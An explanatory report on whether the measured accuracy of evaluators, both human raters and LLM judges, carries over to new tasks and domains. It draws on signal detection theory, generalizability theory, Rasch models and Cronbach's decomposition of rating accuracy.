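# Does an evaluator's measured reliability transfer to other tasks and domains?

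## What an evaluator's accuracy score measures and what transfer means

An evaluator is a person or model that judges the quality or correctness of someone else's work. Teachers who mark essays, referees who review papers and inspectors who check parts on a production line are all evaluators. Large language models now also grade answers, compare the outputs of other models and flag text that breaks a rule. A language model in this role is called a model judge. Evaluators make mistakes, so organisations often test them first on a known-answer set, a collection of cases whose correct judgement somebody has already established.

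Suppose a model judge marks 100 short chemistry answers that experienced teachers have already marked, and it agrees with the teachers on 90. A university then uses it to mark history essays. No person has marked these essays, so the 90% is the only available measure of the judge's accuracy. Chemistry is the source domain, where the evaluator was tested, and history is the target domain, where it will be used. The problem of transfer is how far the test result still holds in the target domain. This is difficult to determine partly because the 90% combines several quantities, and there is no obvious reason to expect them all to transfer equally well.

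### Accuracy and the mix of cases

Accuracy is the share of an evaluator's judgements that match the established answers. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, because it depends on which cases are tested. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Accuracy is therefore 85% for A and 90% for B, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 92%.

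Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of violations the judge catches) and specificity (the share of harmless responses it lets through). A's balanced accuracy is 81% and B's is 75%. These would also be their plain accuracies on a set in which half the responses were violations, if each judge's error rates on violations and on harmless responses stayed the same. B's accuracy would therefore drop 15 points and fall below A's, even though B itself hadn't changed. Which judge is better depends on the use, and someone who has to investigate every false alarm might still prefer B.

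### Agreement and repeatability

Where nobody has established the right answers, researchers fall back on agreement between evaluators. Raw agreement is flattering, because two evaluators who guess will still coincide some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If two evaluators each pass half of the work and agree on 90% of it, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If they each pass 90% of the work, pₑ rises to 0.82 and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

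*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges and reports that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because with three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out every comparison that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Before comparing published agreement figures, it helps to check what each one excludes.

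Evaluators can also rank work in much the same order but differ in how generously they score it. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), analysed essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two trained raters, numbers 13 and 03, gave the same level to only 5 of the 21 essays they shared, yet their scores correlated at 0.66. Rater 03 never gave a lower level than Rater 13. Eckes adds that close agreement does not prove accuracy, since two equally lenient raters will agree with each other and both be wrong. Similarly, in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scoring legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases agreed with one another more than the three human annotators did, but did not track the human consensus.

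Test-retest reliability is the extent to which an evaluator repeats its own judgements on the same cases. An evaluator that always preferred whichever answer came first would score perfectly on it. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, came close to this in tests by Norman and colleagues. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, among the highest they measured, but it had the strongest preference for one position of all 21 judges. Its agreement with the labels in JudgeBench, which record objective correctness, was a kappa of 0.289. The researchers ran every model at the setting that removes random sampling, which partly explains the high repeatability.

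Repeatability can also hide an evaluator's failure to respond to differences that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare this to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven model judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the style, as they should, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict.

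### Discrimination and severity

Raters 13 and 03 differed in severity, the tendency to give low scores or to reject (its opposite is leniency). They were much closer in discrimination, the ability to tell better work from worse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures both. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that each case produces an impression of some strength, and the evaluator says yes when that strength exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Good work produces stronger impressions on average than bad work, but the ranges overlap, so some errors are unavoidable wherever the cut-off lies.

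For an evaluator that accepts or rejects work, the hit rate H is the share of good work that it accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad work that it accepts. The function z converts each rate into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The quantity d′ measures discrimination, the distance between the average impression from good work and the average impression from bad work. A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell good work from bad. The quantity c locates the criterion, and is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one.

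One evaluator has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Its z values are 0.99 and −0.99, so its d′ is 1.99 and its c is 0. Another has a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, which give a d′ of 1.97 and a c of 0.49. The second evaluator discriminates practically as well as the first but is stricter, so it accepts less of both the good and the bad work. The figures for the lenient evaluator in the table below come from Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example. The last three columns give each evaluator's accuracy on sets with different shares of good work.

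| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | 20% good | 50% good | 80% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Strict | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.49 | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Lenient | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 74% | 81% | 88% |

If someone tests the strict evaluator on mostly bad work and then uses it on mostly good work, its accuracy falls from 88% to 74%, even though its discrimination and severity have not changed. Anyone who records only the percentage cannot tell this drop from a loss of skill.

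The mistake has practical consequences. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion, so remedies aimed at failing perception would not work. Different criteria partly explained why radiologists classified the same X-rays differently. Model judges can also err mostly in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check science answers against lists of required points. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its mistakes were lenient, which its overall error rate of 4.7% does not show.

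Some evidence suggests that the criterion, c, is easier to shift than d′. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which covers 13 models, the type of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) accounted for about 29% of the variation in c, other factors aside, and 8% of the variation in d′. Those models were complying with or refusing requests, which is a different task from grading. However, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, shifts both c and d′. The formula for d′ also assumes that impressions of good and bad work follow normal curves of equal width. If they do not, d′ varies with severity, and a single pair of rates is not enough to detect this.

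Severity has to be measured from a reference point. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found that some researchers used the true level of performance and others used the midpoint of the rating scale. The midpoint is a poor choice because a fair marker with a strong class will give marks above it and so appear lenient. Results also depend on the statistic used. When police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form, the first form came out better on one index of leniency and the second came out better on another. A known-answer set removes much of the confusion over reference points because severity is measured from the established answer.

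### Confidence

Many evaluators also report a confidence level with their judgements. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of judgements that are correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this to a judge that reports the probability that an answer is right. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right.

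A judge can be well calibrated without discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that gives every answer a 0.7 probability of being right is perfectly calibrated on a set where 70% of the answers are right, even though it scores right and wrong answers the same. On a set where 40% are right, the same judge would be overconfident by 30 points. Afrin and Shihab therefore treat calibration as local to a particular distribution of cases, and they note that a judge can still rank answers correctly after a change of task while its probabilities become unusable.

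### Rank, level and distance

Transfer can mean that evaluators keep their ranking in a new domain (rank transfer) or that they keep their scores (level transfer). Suppose evaluator A scores 90% in chemistry and 70% in history, while evaluator B scores 80% and 60%. A is still better in history, though both scores are 20 points lower. Rank transfer is enough to choose the better evaluator, but anyone who has promised 90% accuracy also needs level transfer. Level also matters when people use evaluators to count. Judge A in the safety example flagged 196 responses when 83 were violations. Anyone who knows its error rates can correct the count, but only if those rates hold in the new domain.

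If every evaluator's accuracy figure carried over exactly, their order would too. In practice figures shift, and evaluators with similar figures can easily change places. In Norman and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the labels on 84.8% of MT-Bench cases and GPT-4o on 83.2%. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 95.6% and GPT-4o fell to 66.7%, so their order held. Claude Haiku 4.5 tied with GPT-4o at 83.2% on MT-Bench but was 16 points ahead of it on JudgeBench.

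It also matters how much the new cases differ from those used to test the evaluator. The smallest change is to new cases of the same task, such as another batch of short chemistry answers. Even then, 90 correct out of 100 is compatible with a long-run accuracy of roughly 83% to 94%, assuming that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A larger change keeps the subject but alters the task or the format, for instance from short answers to laboratory reports, or from giving marks to choosing the better of two answers. The largest change is to a new subject, such as from chemistry to history. A new subject commonly brings a new format too, so either or both could cause a fall in accuracy. The new cases may also be harder, and difficulty is awkward to match, since Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found little overlap between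 the cases that are hard for people to judge and those that are hard for models.

### A trait of the evaluator or of the pairing

Most decisions to trust a tested evaluator rest on the view that accuracy is a stable trait that the evaluator carries from task to task. On this view, a good result on one task is a reason to trust the evaluator on others, and a bad result is a reason to look for another evaluator. Junhyuk Choi and colleagues come close to this view in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), where they interpret a low reliability coefficient as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

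On the rival view, accuracy belongs to an evaluator paired with a task, so a score means little without its task. Zhu objects to Choi and colleagues' reading on these grounds, because such a coefficient depends on how widely the scored work varies in quality. He demonstrates this with a different coefficient, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank answers consistently. It was 0.522 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 on error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Chen and colleagues likewise define their two scores for a judge relative to a set of cases and a family of edits, and hold that the scores mean nothing without them.

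Zhu's argument rules out reading that kind of coefficient as a trait, but it does not show that evaluators lack stable traits. Testing for those requires comparing how the same evaluators perform on several tasks. Their ranking should stay much the same from task to task if the trait view is right, but change substantially if the pairing view is right, in which case each new task will need its own known-answer set. Performance could well combine a general component that stays the same on every task with an evaluator-by-task component that changes, and the balance could differ from one measure to another. For example, a marker may be strict in every subject but know only one of them well.

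Research on skill transfer often measures how well people or models produce work, which is a different ability from judging it. Claude Haiku 4.5 only had to decide whether an answer contained each point on a checklist, which is much easier than writing the answer. Conversely, a person who solves a problem fluently by one method may mark down a correct solution that uses another. Exam results and problem-solving scores are therefore indirect evidence about evaluators, and their strength depends on how closely the two abilities are related in the subject being evaluated.

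## Separating general ability from task-specific skill in the data

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for dividing the variation in scores among its sources, so it can estimate how much of the difference between evaluators is general and how much is specific to particular tasks. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the defining work on it in 1972. The theory extends classical test theory, which splits an observed score into a true score and a single error term. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, explains that generalizability theory separates that error into parts with different causes. Researchers usually apply it to students' test scores and treat the raters as a source of error, but the mathematics works equally well if evaluators take the students' place and their accuracy is the score.

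### The components of an accuracy score

Suppose that several evaluators each judge known-answer sets for several tasks. The accuracy of evaluator e on task t is

Xₑₜ = μ + νₑ + νₜ + νₑₜ + εₑₜ

Here μ is the grand mean over all evaluators and tasks. The evaluator effect νₑ is how far this evaluator's average is from μ, and the task effect νₜ reflects how easy or hard the task is for everybody. The evaluator-by-task effect νₑₜ is how much better or worse this evaluator does on this task than those two effects predict. The sampling error εₑₜ arises because a test contains a limited number of cases.

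In the earlier example, evaluator A scored 90% in chemistry and 70% in history, and B scored 80% and 60%. If we ignore sampling error, the grand mean is 75%, A is 5 points above it, B is 5 points below it, and chemistry is 10 points easier than average and history 10 points harder. Adding these effects to the grand mean gives all four scores exactly, so there is no evaluator-by-task effect. Now suppose that B had scored 80% in both subjects. A and B would have the same average and would differ only through the evaluator-by-task effect, with A scoring 5 points better than predicted in chemistry and 5 points worse in history.

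An evaluator-by-task effect often means that the ranking of evaluators changes from task to task, but it can also arise when the ranking holds and only the gaps between evaluators change. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability of Military Performance Measurements*, gives a hypothetical case with no such effect. Observers time five soldiers as they load a revolver, deal with a stoppage and unload it. The variance between soldiers is 14.1 and the variance between tasks is 20.0, but the soldier-by-task variance is zero. The soldiers therefore rank the same on every task, but because times differ a good deal between tasks, a soldier's time on one is a poor guide to their time on another.

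Generalizability theory has one coefficient for ranking people and another for measuring their absolute level. The generalizability coefficient counts only the errors that change the ranking, while the index of dependability also counts differences in task difficulty. In the worked example in NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), the variance between people is 0.25, and the error variance is 0.09 for ranking and 0.12 for level. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74, and the index of dependability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68.

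### The expected correlation between two tasks

Researchers often test the same evaluators on two tasks and correlate the scores. The task effect adds the same amount to every evaluator's score on a task, so it cannot influence the correlation. Only the evaluator effect appears in both scores. If the evaluator-by-task effects on the two tasks are unrelated, and the sampling errors are too, the covariance between the scores is the evaluator variance, σ²(e). The variance of the scores on either task is σ²(e) + σ²(et) + σ²(ε). A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so its expected value is approximately

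r = σ²(e) / [σ²(e) + σ²(et) + σ²(ε)]

Suppose that the evaluator effects have a standard deviation of 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and that the evaluator-by-task effects do too. Each variance is 0.04² = 0.0016. The sampling variance of an accuracy p on n cases is p(1 − p)/n, which for an accuracy near 0.8 and 100 cases is also 0.0016. The expected correlation is then 0.0016/0.0048 = 0.33. Without sampling error it would be 0.0016/0.0032 = 0.50. With 1,000 cases the sampling variance falls to 0.00016 and the expected correlation is 0.48. (If all the evaluators judge the same cases, the sampling variance is somewhat smaller than this, because an unusually hard batch lowers everybody's score and leaves the order alone.)

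These correlations support only weak predictions. An evaluator that scored 8 points above average on 100 source cases is predicted to score only about 2.7 points above average on the target task, a third of its original lead. If the effects are normally distributed, the better of two evaluators on the source test has about a 61% chance of also doing better on a target test of the same length. With unlimited cases on both tasks, that chance would rise only to 67%.

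The derivation does not assume normal distributions, but it does treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection, which Brennan concedes is seldom literally true. The formula gives the average correlation for the kinds of task in the study, and closely related tasks may correlate more strongly. For example, chemistry and physics presumably draw on some of the same knowledge, so an evaluator that does unexpectedly well in one will probably do well in the other.

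### Correcting for unreliability

The gap between 0.33 and 0.50 comes entirely from short tests, and there is an old method for removing it. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, recounts that Spearman blamed the low correlations in earlier studies of intelligence partly on poor measurement. Spearman's correction is

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(R₁R₂)

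R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the scores on the two tasks. Reliability here means the share of the variation between evaluators on one task that is not sampling error. With 100 cases, each task's reliability is 0.0032/0.0048 = 0.67, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.33 by 0.67 recovers the true correlation of 0.50.

| Cases per task | Sampling variance | Reliability | Expected correlation | Corrected correlation |
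|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0064 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00016 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Researchers don't know the variances in advance, so they have to estimate the reliability. One way is to split a task's cases into random halves and correlate the evaluators' scores on the two halves. In the example with 100 cases, the halves would correlate at 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r/(1 + r), adjusts this for the full set of cases and gives 0.67. Test-retest reliability would be wrong here because it misses the error from sampling the cases. Many model judges give almost identical scores when rerun, so a correction based on test-retest reliability would change almost nothing.

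Testing more evaluators does not solve the problem either. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that more observations do not reduce the gap between the observed and true correlations. With 500 evaluators and 100 cases per task, a researcher would only get a more precise estimate of the observed correlation, 0.33.

Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats several cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, including that correcting a correlation for measurement error does not improve the measures or their power to predict. The corrected 0.50 describes how closely the underlying abilities are related. For someone choosing an evaluator with only a 100-case test, the uncorrected figure is a better guide to how well the choice will work. When the reliabilities are poorly estimated, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, and Schumacker advises reporting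 it as 1.

### More cases or more tasks

Testing on more cases reduces sampling error, but only testing on more tasks reduces the error from the evaluator-by-task effect. If a tester spreads 1,000 cases equally over four tasks instead of using them all on one, the evaluator-by-task variance in the average score falls from 0.0016 to 0.0004, while the sampling variance stays at 0.00016. The generalizability coefficient rises from 0.48 to 0.74.

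This coefficient concerns an evaluator's average over many tasks, but most users want to know about one new task. The correlation between the test result and an evaluator's true accuracy on one new task rises less, from 0.49 to 0.61. It could not exceed 0.71 even with unlimited source tasks, because the new task has its own evaluator-by-task effect, which users can measure only with known answers from that task.

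Task-specific components can be much larger than in this example. Brennan analyses a Californian science assessment in which students rotated through five practical tasks, such as identifying a rock and finding out why fish in a lake were dying. Three raters scored every task. The variance between students was 0.298 and the student-by-task variance was 0.493, so scores on two tasks would correlate at about 0.38 even without error. Two raters' scores on the same task would correlate at about 0.84, but one rater's scores on two different tasks would correlate at only about 0.32. Ten tasks with one rater gave a more dependable result than five tasks with three raters, despite needing fewer ratings. These figures describe students doing science, not evaluators judging it, but they show that a measurement can be very reliable on one task and still predict performance on another task poorly.

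Brennan connects this to the reliability–validity paradox. If testers always use the same task, whatever is peculiar to that task becomes part of what they measure reliably. Reliability goes up, but the result may become less informative about other tasks. A known-answer set that thoroughly covers one narrow task has the same weakness.

A similar limit applies when model judges rank other AI systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgements from nine model judges and separated the variation due to systems, questions and judges. The judges disagreed about which systems were better, and adding questions could not remove this disagreement. On MT-Bench questions, the reliability of a single judge's ranking could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the judge scored. With only the six current-generation judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80. When judges compared pairs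 of answers instead of scoring each answer separately, the ceiling was 0.99. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the evaluators and the judgement format, so borrowing an estimate from a different set-up is risky.

### Modelling severity with the many-facet Rasch model

Accuracy mixes severity with discrimination, so researchers who study raters often model severity separately. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, present in this basic form:

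ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δₜ − αⱼ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives a score of k to case n on task t, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one step lower. The left side is the logarithm of the odds between the two scores, in units called logits. On the right, θₙ is the quality of the case, δₜ is the difficulty of the task, αⱼ is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from one score to the next. Suppose the other terms add up to 1 for an essay. When choosing between the two scores, a rater with a severity of 0 will choose the higher one 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 will choose it 50% of the time.

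These terms can be estimated separately only if the raters' work overlaps. If one rater marks only chemistry and another marks only history, low marks in one subject could come from a strict rater or a difficult task, and the data can't show which. The German essay test described in the Council of Europe chapter created overlap by having two raters mark each essay and an additional rater mark two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads.

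The severity term αⱼ has no subscript for the task. In this basic model, a rater who is one logit stricter than a colleague in chemistry is therefore also one logit stricter in history, so the equation expresses the trait view of severity. Whether real raters behave this way is an empirical question. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model rather than adjusting the model to fit the data. A poor fit is then evidence that severity is not constant.

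A direct test adds a rater-by-task term:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δₜ − αⱼ − φⱼₜ − τₖ

If φⱼₜ is positive, rater j is stricter on task t than their general severity would predict. Analysts usually estimate the other terms first, hold them fixed, and then estimate φⱼₜ from the variation in scores that those terms don't explain. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a t statistic, and analysts commonly treat values above 2 or below −2 as notable.

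A significant rater-by-task term means that the rater's severity on that task differs from their severity elsewhere by more than chance would readily explain. A severity correction based on other tasks would then be wrong for this one. The rater may still tell strong work from weak work as well on that task as on others. The size of the term also matters, because with thousands of ratings a trivial difference can be significant. With many rater-task pairs, about one in twenty will pass the threshold by luck. If every rater becomes stricter on a new task, the model attributes the change to the task's difficulty, and no rater-by-task term will show it.

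The same method can test whether a rater's severity changes with other features of a test. In the essay data, Eckes found that raters' severity varied across three scoring criteria (overall impression, treatment of the task, and language), even within a single writing task. Of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, 10 had t values of 2 or more in either direction, nearly four times the number expected by chance. Severity was steady across examinees. Only 4% of the combinations of rater and examinee had t values that large, and no rater was detectably stricter with women or with men.

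The effect of a prompt can depend on which model is judging. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores overall, but 43.8% on summarisation. Prompting strategy accounted for only 1.2% overall, while the interaction between judge and strategy accounted for 5.6%. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave much lower scores than the others under a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples, but not under other strategies. These differences concern how severely the judges score and don't directly measure their accuracy.

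### Why severity is easier to model than accuracy

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of each case from the ratings themselves, so it needs no established answers. This limits what the results can show about accuracy. If all the raters reward confident but mistaken answers, the estimated quality of those answers goes up and no rater appears to have made an error. Severity is likewise relative to the other raters in the analysis.

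The basic model also gives each rater only one number. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, point out that it treats all raters as equally consistent, where consistency means giving similar scores to work of similar quality. An earlier model of theirs adds a parameter for this. The log-odds of a score above k become

αₜ αⱼ (θₙ − bₜₖ − εⱼ)

In this formula, εⱼ is the rater's severity, bₜₖ is the threshold for scoring above k on the task, and αⱼ is now the rater's consistency. The task's own parameter, αₜ, reflects how well it separates good work from bad. Suppose αₜ is 1 and two pieces of work lie half a logit above and half a logit below a rater's threshold. A rater with a consistency of 2.0 scores the better piece above k 73% of the time and the worse piece 27% of the time. With a consistency of 0.8, the figures are 60% and 40%. The second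 rater is no stricter but separates the two pieces much less well, which is close to having a lower d′.

Uto and Ueno's generalised model combines consistency with severity and with each rater's habits in using the scale, such as avoiding extreme scores. Their estimation method gave usable results with as few as 30 examinees, three tasks and five raters. But even this model measures consistency against qualities estimated from the ratings, so a lone rater who is right when everyone else is wrong will look inconsistent. Replacing the estimated qualities with established answers would bring the consistency parameter much closer to measuring accuracy. To find out whether consistency transfers, a researcher would still have to let it vary by task, because using a single value for each rater assumes that it transfers.

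### How the choice of evaluators changes the correlation

The correlation between two tasks depends on how much the evaluators differ in general ability, which depends partly on who is in the study. In the table below, the evaluator-by-task standard deviation stays at 0.04 and only the spread of general ability changes.

| Standard deviation of general ability | True correlation | Expected correlation with 100 cases |
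|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The evaluators' accuracy shifts from task to task by the same amount in all three rows. But a reader who saw only the correlations might conclude that skill is mostly task-specific in the top row and mostly general in the bottom row.

Statisticians call the fall in correlation among similar candidates range restriction. It is likely whenever an organisation has already screened out its weak evaluators. It also explains Zhu's finding that a reliability coefficient can change greatly with the spread in answer quality, even when the judge's error rate stays the same. Anand found a similar effect when model judges scored only ten current frontier models. Differences between those systems explained just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets.

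Mixing very weak and very strong evaluators raises the correlation between tasks. Suppose half the evaluators have a general accuracy of 0.60 and half have 0.90, with no differences in general ability within either group. With the same evaluator-by-task effects as before, the true correlation between tasks would be about 0.93, but within the strong group it would be zero. A source test would then help a buyer avoid the weak evaluators but not choose among the strong ones. A high correlation across models of very different sizes may therefore be little help in choosing between two leading models. It is more informative to report the evaluator-by-task standard deviation, in percentage points, alongside the correlation among the evaluators that somebody might use.

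### Shared habits that look like shared skill

A large evaluator effect shows that evaluators differ in some stable way, but not necessarily in skill. The neutral, strict and lenient evaluators in the first section had practically the same discrimination but different accuracies on a set with 80% good work. If a second task also had 80% good work and their habits stayed the same, their accuracies would not change, and accuracy on the two tasks would correlate perfectly. This would look like strong evidence for general ability, even though the only stable difference is in severity. On a target task with 20% good work, the order would reverse, and the lenient evaluator would go from best to worst. Crow and Hammond examined such response habits among people who judge other people.

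Model judges have other tendencies that could produce the same illusion. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on the material's surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that relied on surface form could therefore beat chance on several benchmarks without assessing the content of any answer.

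If anything, correcting for unreliability makes this problem worse, because the correction removes the effect of random error but not the effect of a habit. In Zhu's study, the judge's errors clustered within questions and answers, and the internal-consistency coefficient was 0.522. Random errors at the judge's measured rates would have given 0.470 on average, so the coefficient counted some repeated mistakes as consistency.

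Researchers can reduce the risk by using the same proportion of good work in every set, or better, by deliberately varying it, and by correlating d′ and c separately. They can also use partial correlation, which Spearman introduced in 1904, to estimate the relationship between two scores with a third variable held constant. If the correlation in accuracy largely disappears once severity is held constant, most of the apparent general ability was probably a shared habit of leniency or strictness. If the correlation remains, some other habit could still be responsible, such as a preference for longer answers. To test for that, a researcher would need cases in which the habit leads to the wrong verdict.

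## Are people who judge well on one task good at others?

Psychologists encountered the problem of shared habits in the 1950s, while studying what makes someone a "good judge" of other people. In a typical study, a judge met someone and then guessed how that person had answered a personality questionnaire. The closer the guesses were to the person's actual answers, the more accurate the judge was considered. According to Borman's *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979), three reviews of this research, published between 1937 and 1955, concluded that people with certain personal qualities judge others well in a variety of settings. Lee Cronbach's analysis of the accuracy scores soon cast doubt on that conclusion.

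### Cronbach's four components

Cronbach (1954; published as a journal article in 1955) argued in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* that a single accuracy score combines abilities that may have little to do with each other. His method compares a rater's scores for several people on several qualities with the true scores and splits the error into four parts.

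In the table below, four raters each score two employees, Ann and Ben, on planning and on rapport with colleagues. Every score is wrong by one point, so an overall measure of error would be the same for all four raters.

| | Ann, planning | Ann, rapport | Ben, planning | Ben, rapport | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | |
| Rater 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Elevation |
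| Rater 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Differential elevation |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Stereotype accuracy |
| Rater 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Differential accuracy |

Elevation compares the rater's average score with the true average, so it is close to severity. Rater 1 scores everything one point too high but gets every comparison right. Differential elevation concerns each person's overall level. Ann and Ben both truly average 4, but Rater 2 gives Ann an average of 5 and Ben an average of 3. Stereotype accuracy is knowing how people in general score on each quality. Rater 3 wrongly thinks these employees plan better than they get on with colleagues. Differential accuracy is knowing which person is strong in which quality, after removing the other three parts. Rater 4 has none and misses that Ann is the better planner and Ben has the better rapport.

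Averaged over all the scores, the parts add up exactly:

mean squared error = E² + DE² + SA² + DA²

Each part measures error, despite the word "accuracy" in two of the names, so lower is better.

Apart from elevation, each part also depends on how widely the rater spreads the scores. If s is the standard deviation of the rater's scores, σ is that of the true scores and r is the correlation between them, then

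squared error = s² + σ² − 2rsσ

The error is smallest when s equals rσ, so a rater with limited insight should make only small distinctions. If a rater's scores correlate at 0.40 with the true scores and vary as much as they do, the error is 1.2σ², 20% more than if the rater gave everyone the average. A rater who makes small distinctions can therefore look more accurate than one with more insight.

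Cronbach found signs of this in data from Cornell University, where eight applicants for interviewing jobs interviewed one another and predicted one another's answers to a questionnaire. Those who scored well for differential accuracy on some questions also scored well on others, with a consistency coefficient of 0.73. The spread of their predictions was consistent (0.79), but the correlations, which reflect whether an interviewer knew who would give the higher answers, were much less so (0.18). Eight people are too few to generalise from, and Cronbach offered the numbers only as an illustration.

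Consistency can also depend on the cases. In research by W. J. Crow that Cronbach discusses, judges predicted the first word that each of ten patients would miss on a vocabulary test and the highest level that each would reach. For five patients, the judges who did better on one prediction also did significantly better on the other, but for two patients they did significantly worse on it. The judges tended to assume that the two results would go together, and a judge who assumed this could be right about both only when the patient fitted the assumption. If Crow had happened to use only patients who fitted it, he would have found what looked like a general skill.

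In 1957, Crow and Kenneth Hammond tested whether accuracy in judging generalizes. According to Borman, they found that raters' response habits were consistent across situations. When they removed the effect of these habits and measured only differential accuracy, consistency fell to nearly zero. They concluded that leniency and a habit of using only part of the scale might well have produced the consistency found in earlier studies. V. B. Cline found in a 1964 study that an overall error score correlated at only 0.25 with differential accuracy, so two researchers who tested the same people with different measures could have picked out different good judges.

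### Rating performance in two jobs

Crow and Hammond's result might mean that people have no stable ability to judge others, or only that the ability does not carry over between very different situations. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, tested a narrower range of situations by asking whether people who judge performance accurately in one job also do so in another. He measured only differential accuracy, which is the correlation, for each quality, between a rater's scores for several people and those people's true scores. Rating everyone generously or spreading the scores widely could not affect this measure.

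Performance at work seldom has known true scores, so Borman had to create them. He prepared 16 scripts, eight of a recruiter interviewing a candidate and eight of a manager talking to a problem subordinate. Each script portrayed preset levels of performance on six qualities for the recruiter, such as asking relevant questions, or seven for the manager. Actors performed the scripts on videotapes lasting five to nine minutes. Fourteen experts, half graduate students and half practising psychologists, studied the scripts and rated the performances. They agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement) of 0.97. Their average ratings also correlated strongly with the intended levels (median 0.91), and Borman used these averages as the true scores.

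The raters, 146 college students, watched and rated the eight performances in one job, then returned about a week later to do the same for the other. The consistency of their accuracy across the two jobs was 0.46, which Borman called moderate. If that figure is the correlation between jobs and the scores are roughly normal, a student who was more accurate than another on one job had about a 65% chance of being more accurate on the other job too.

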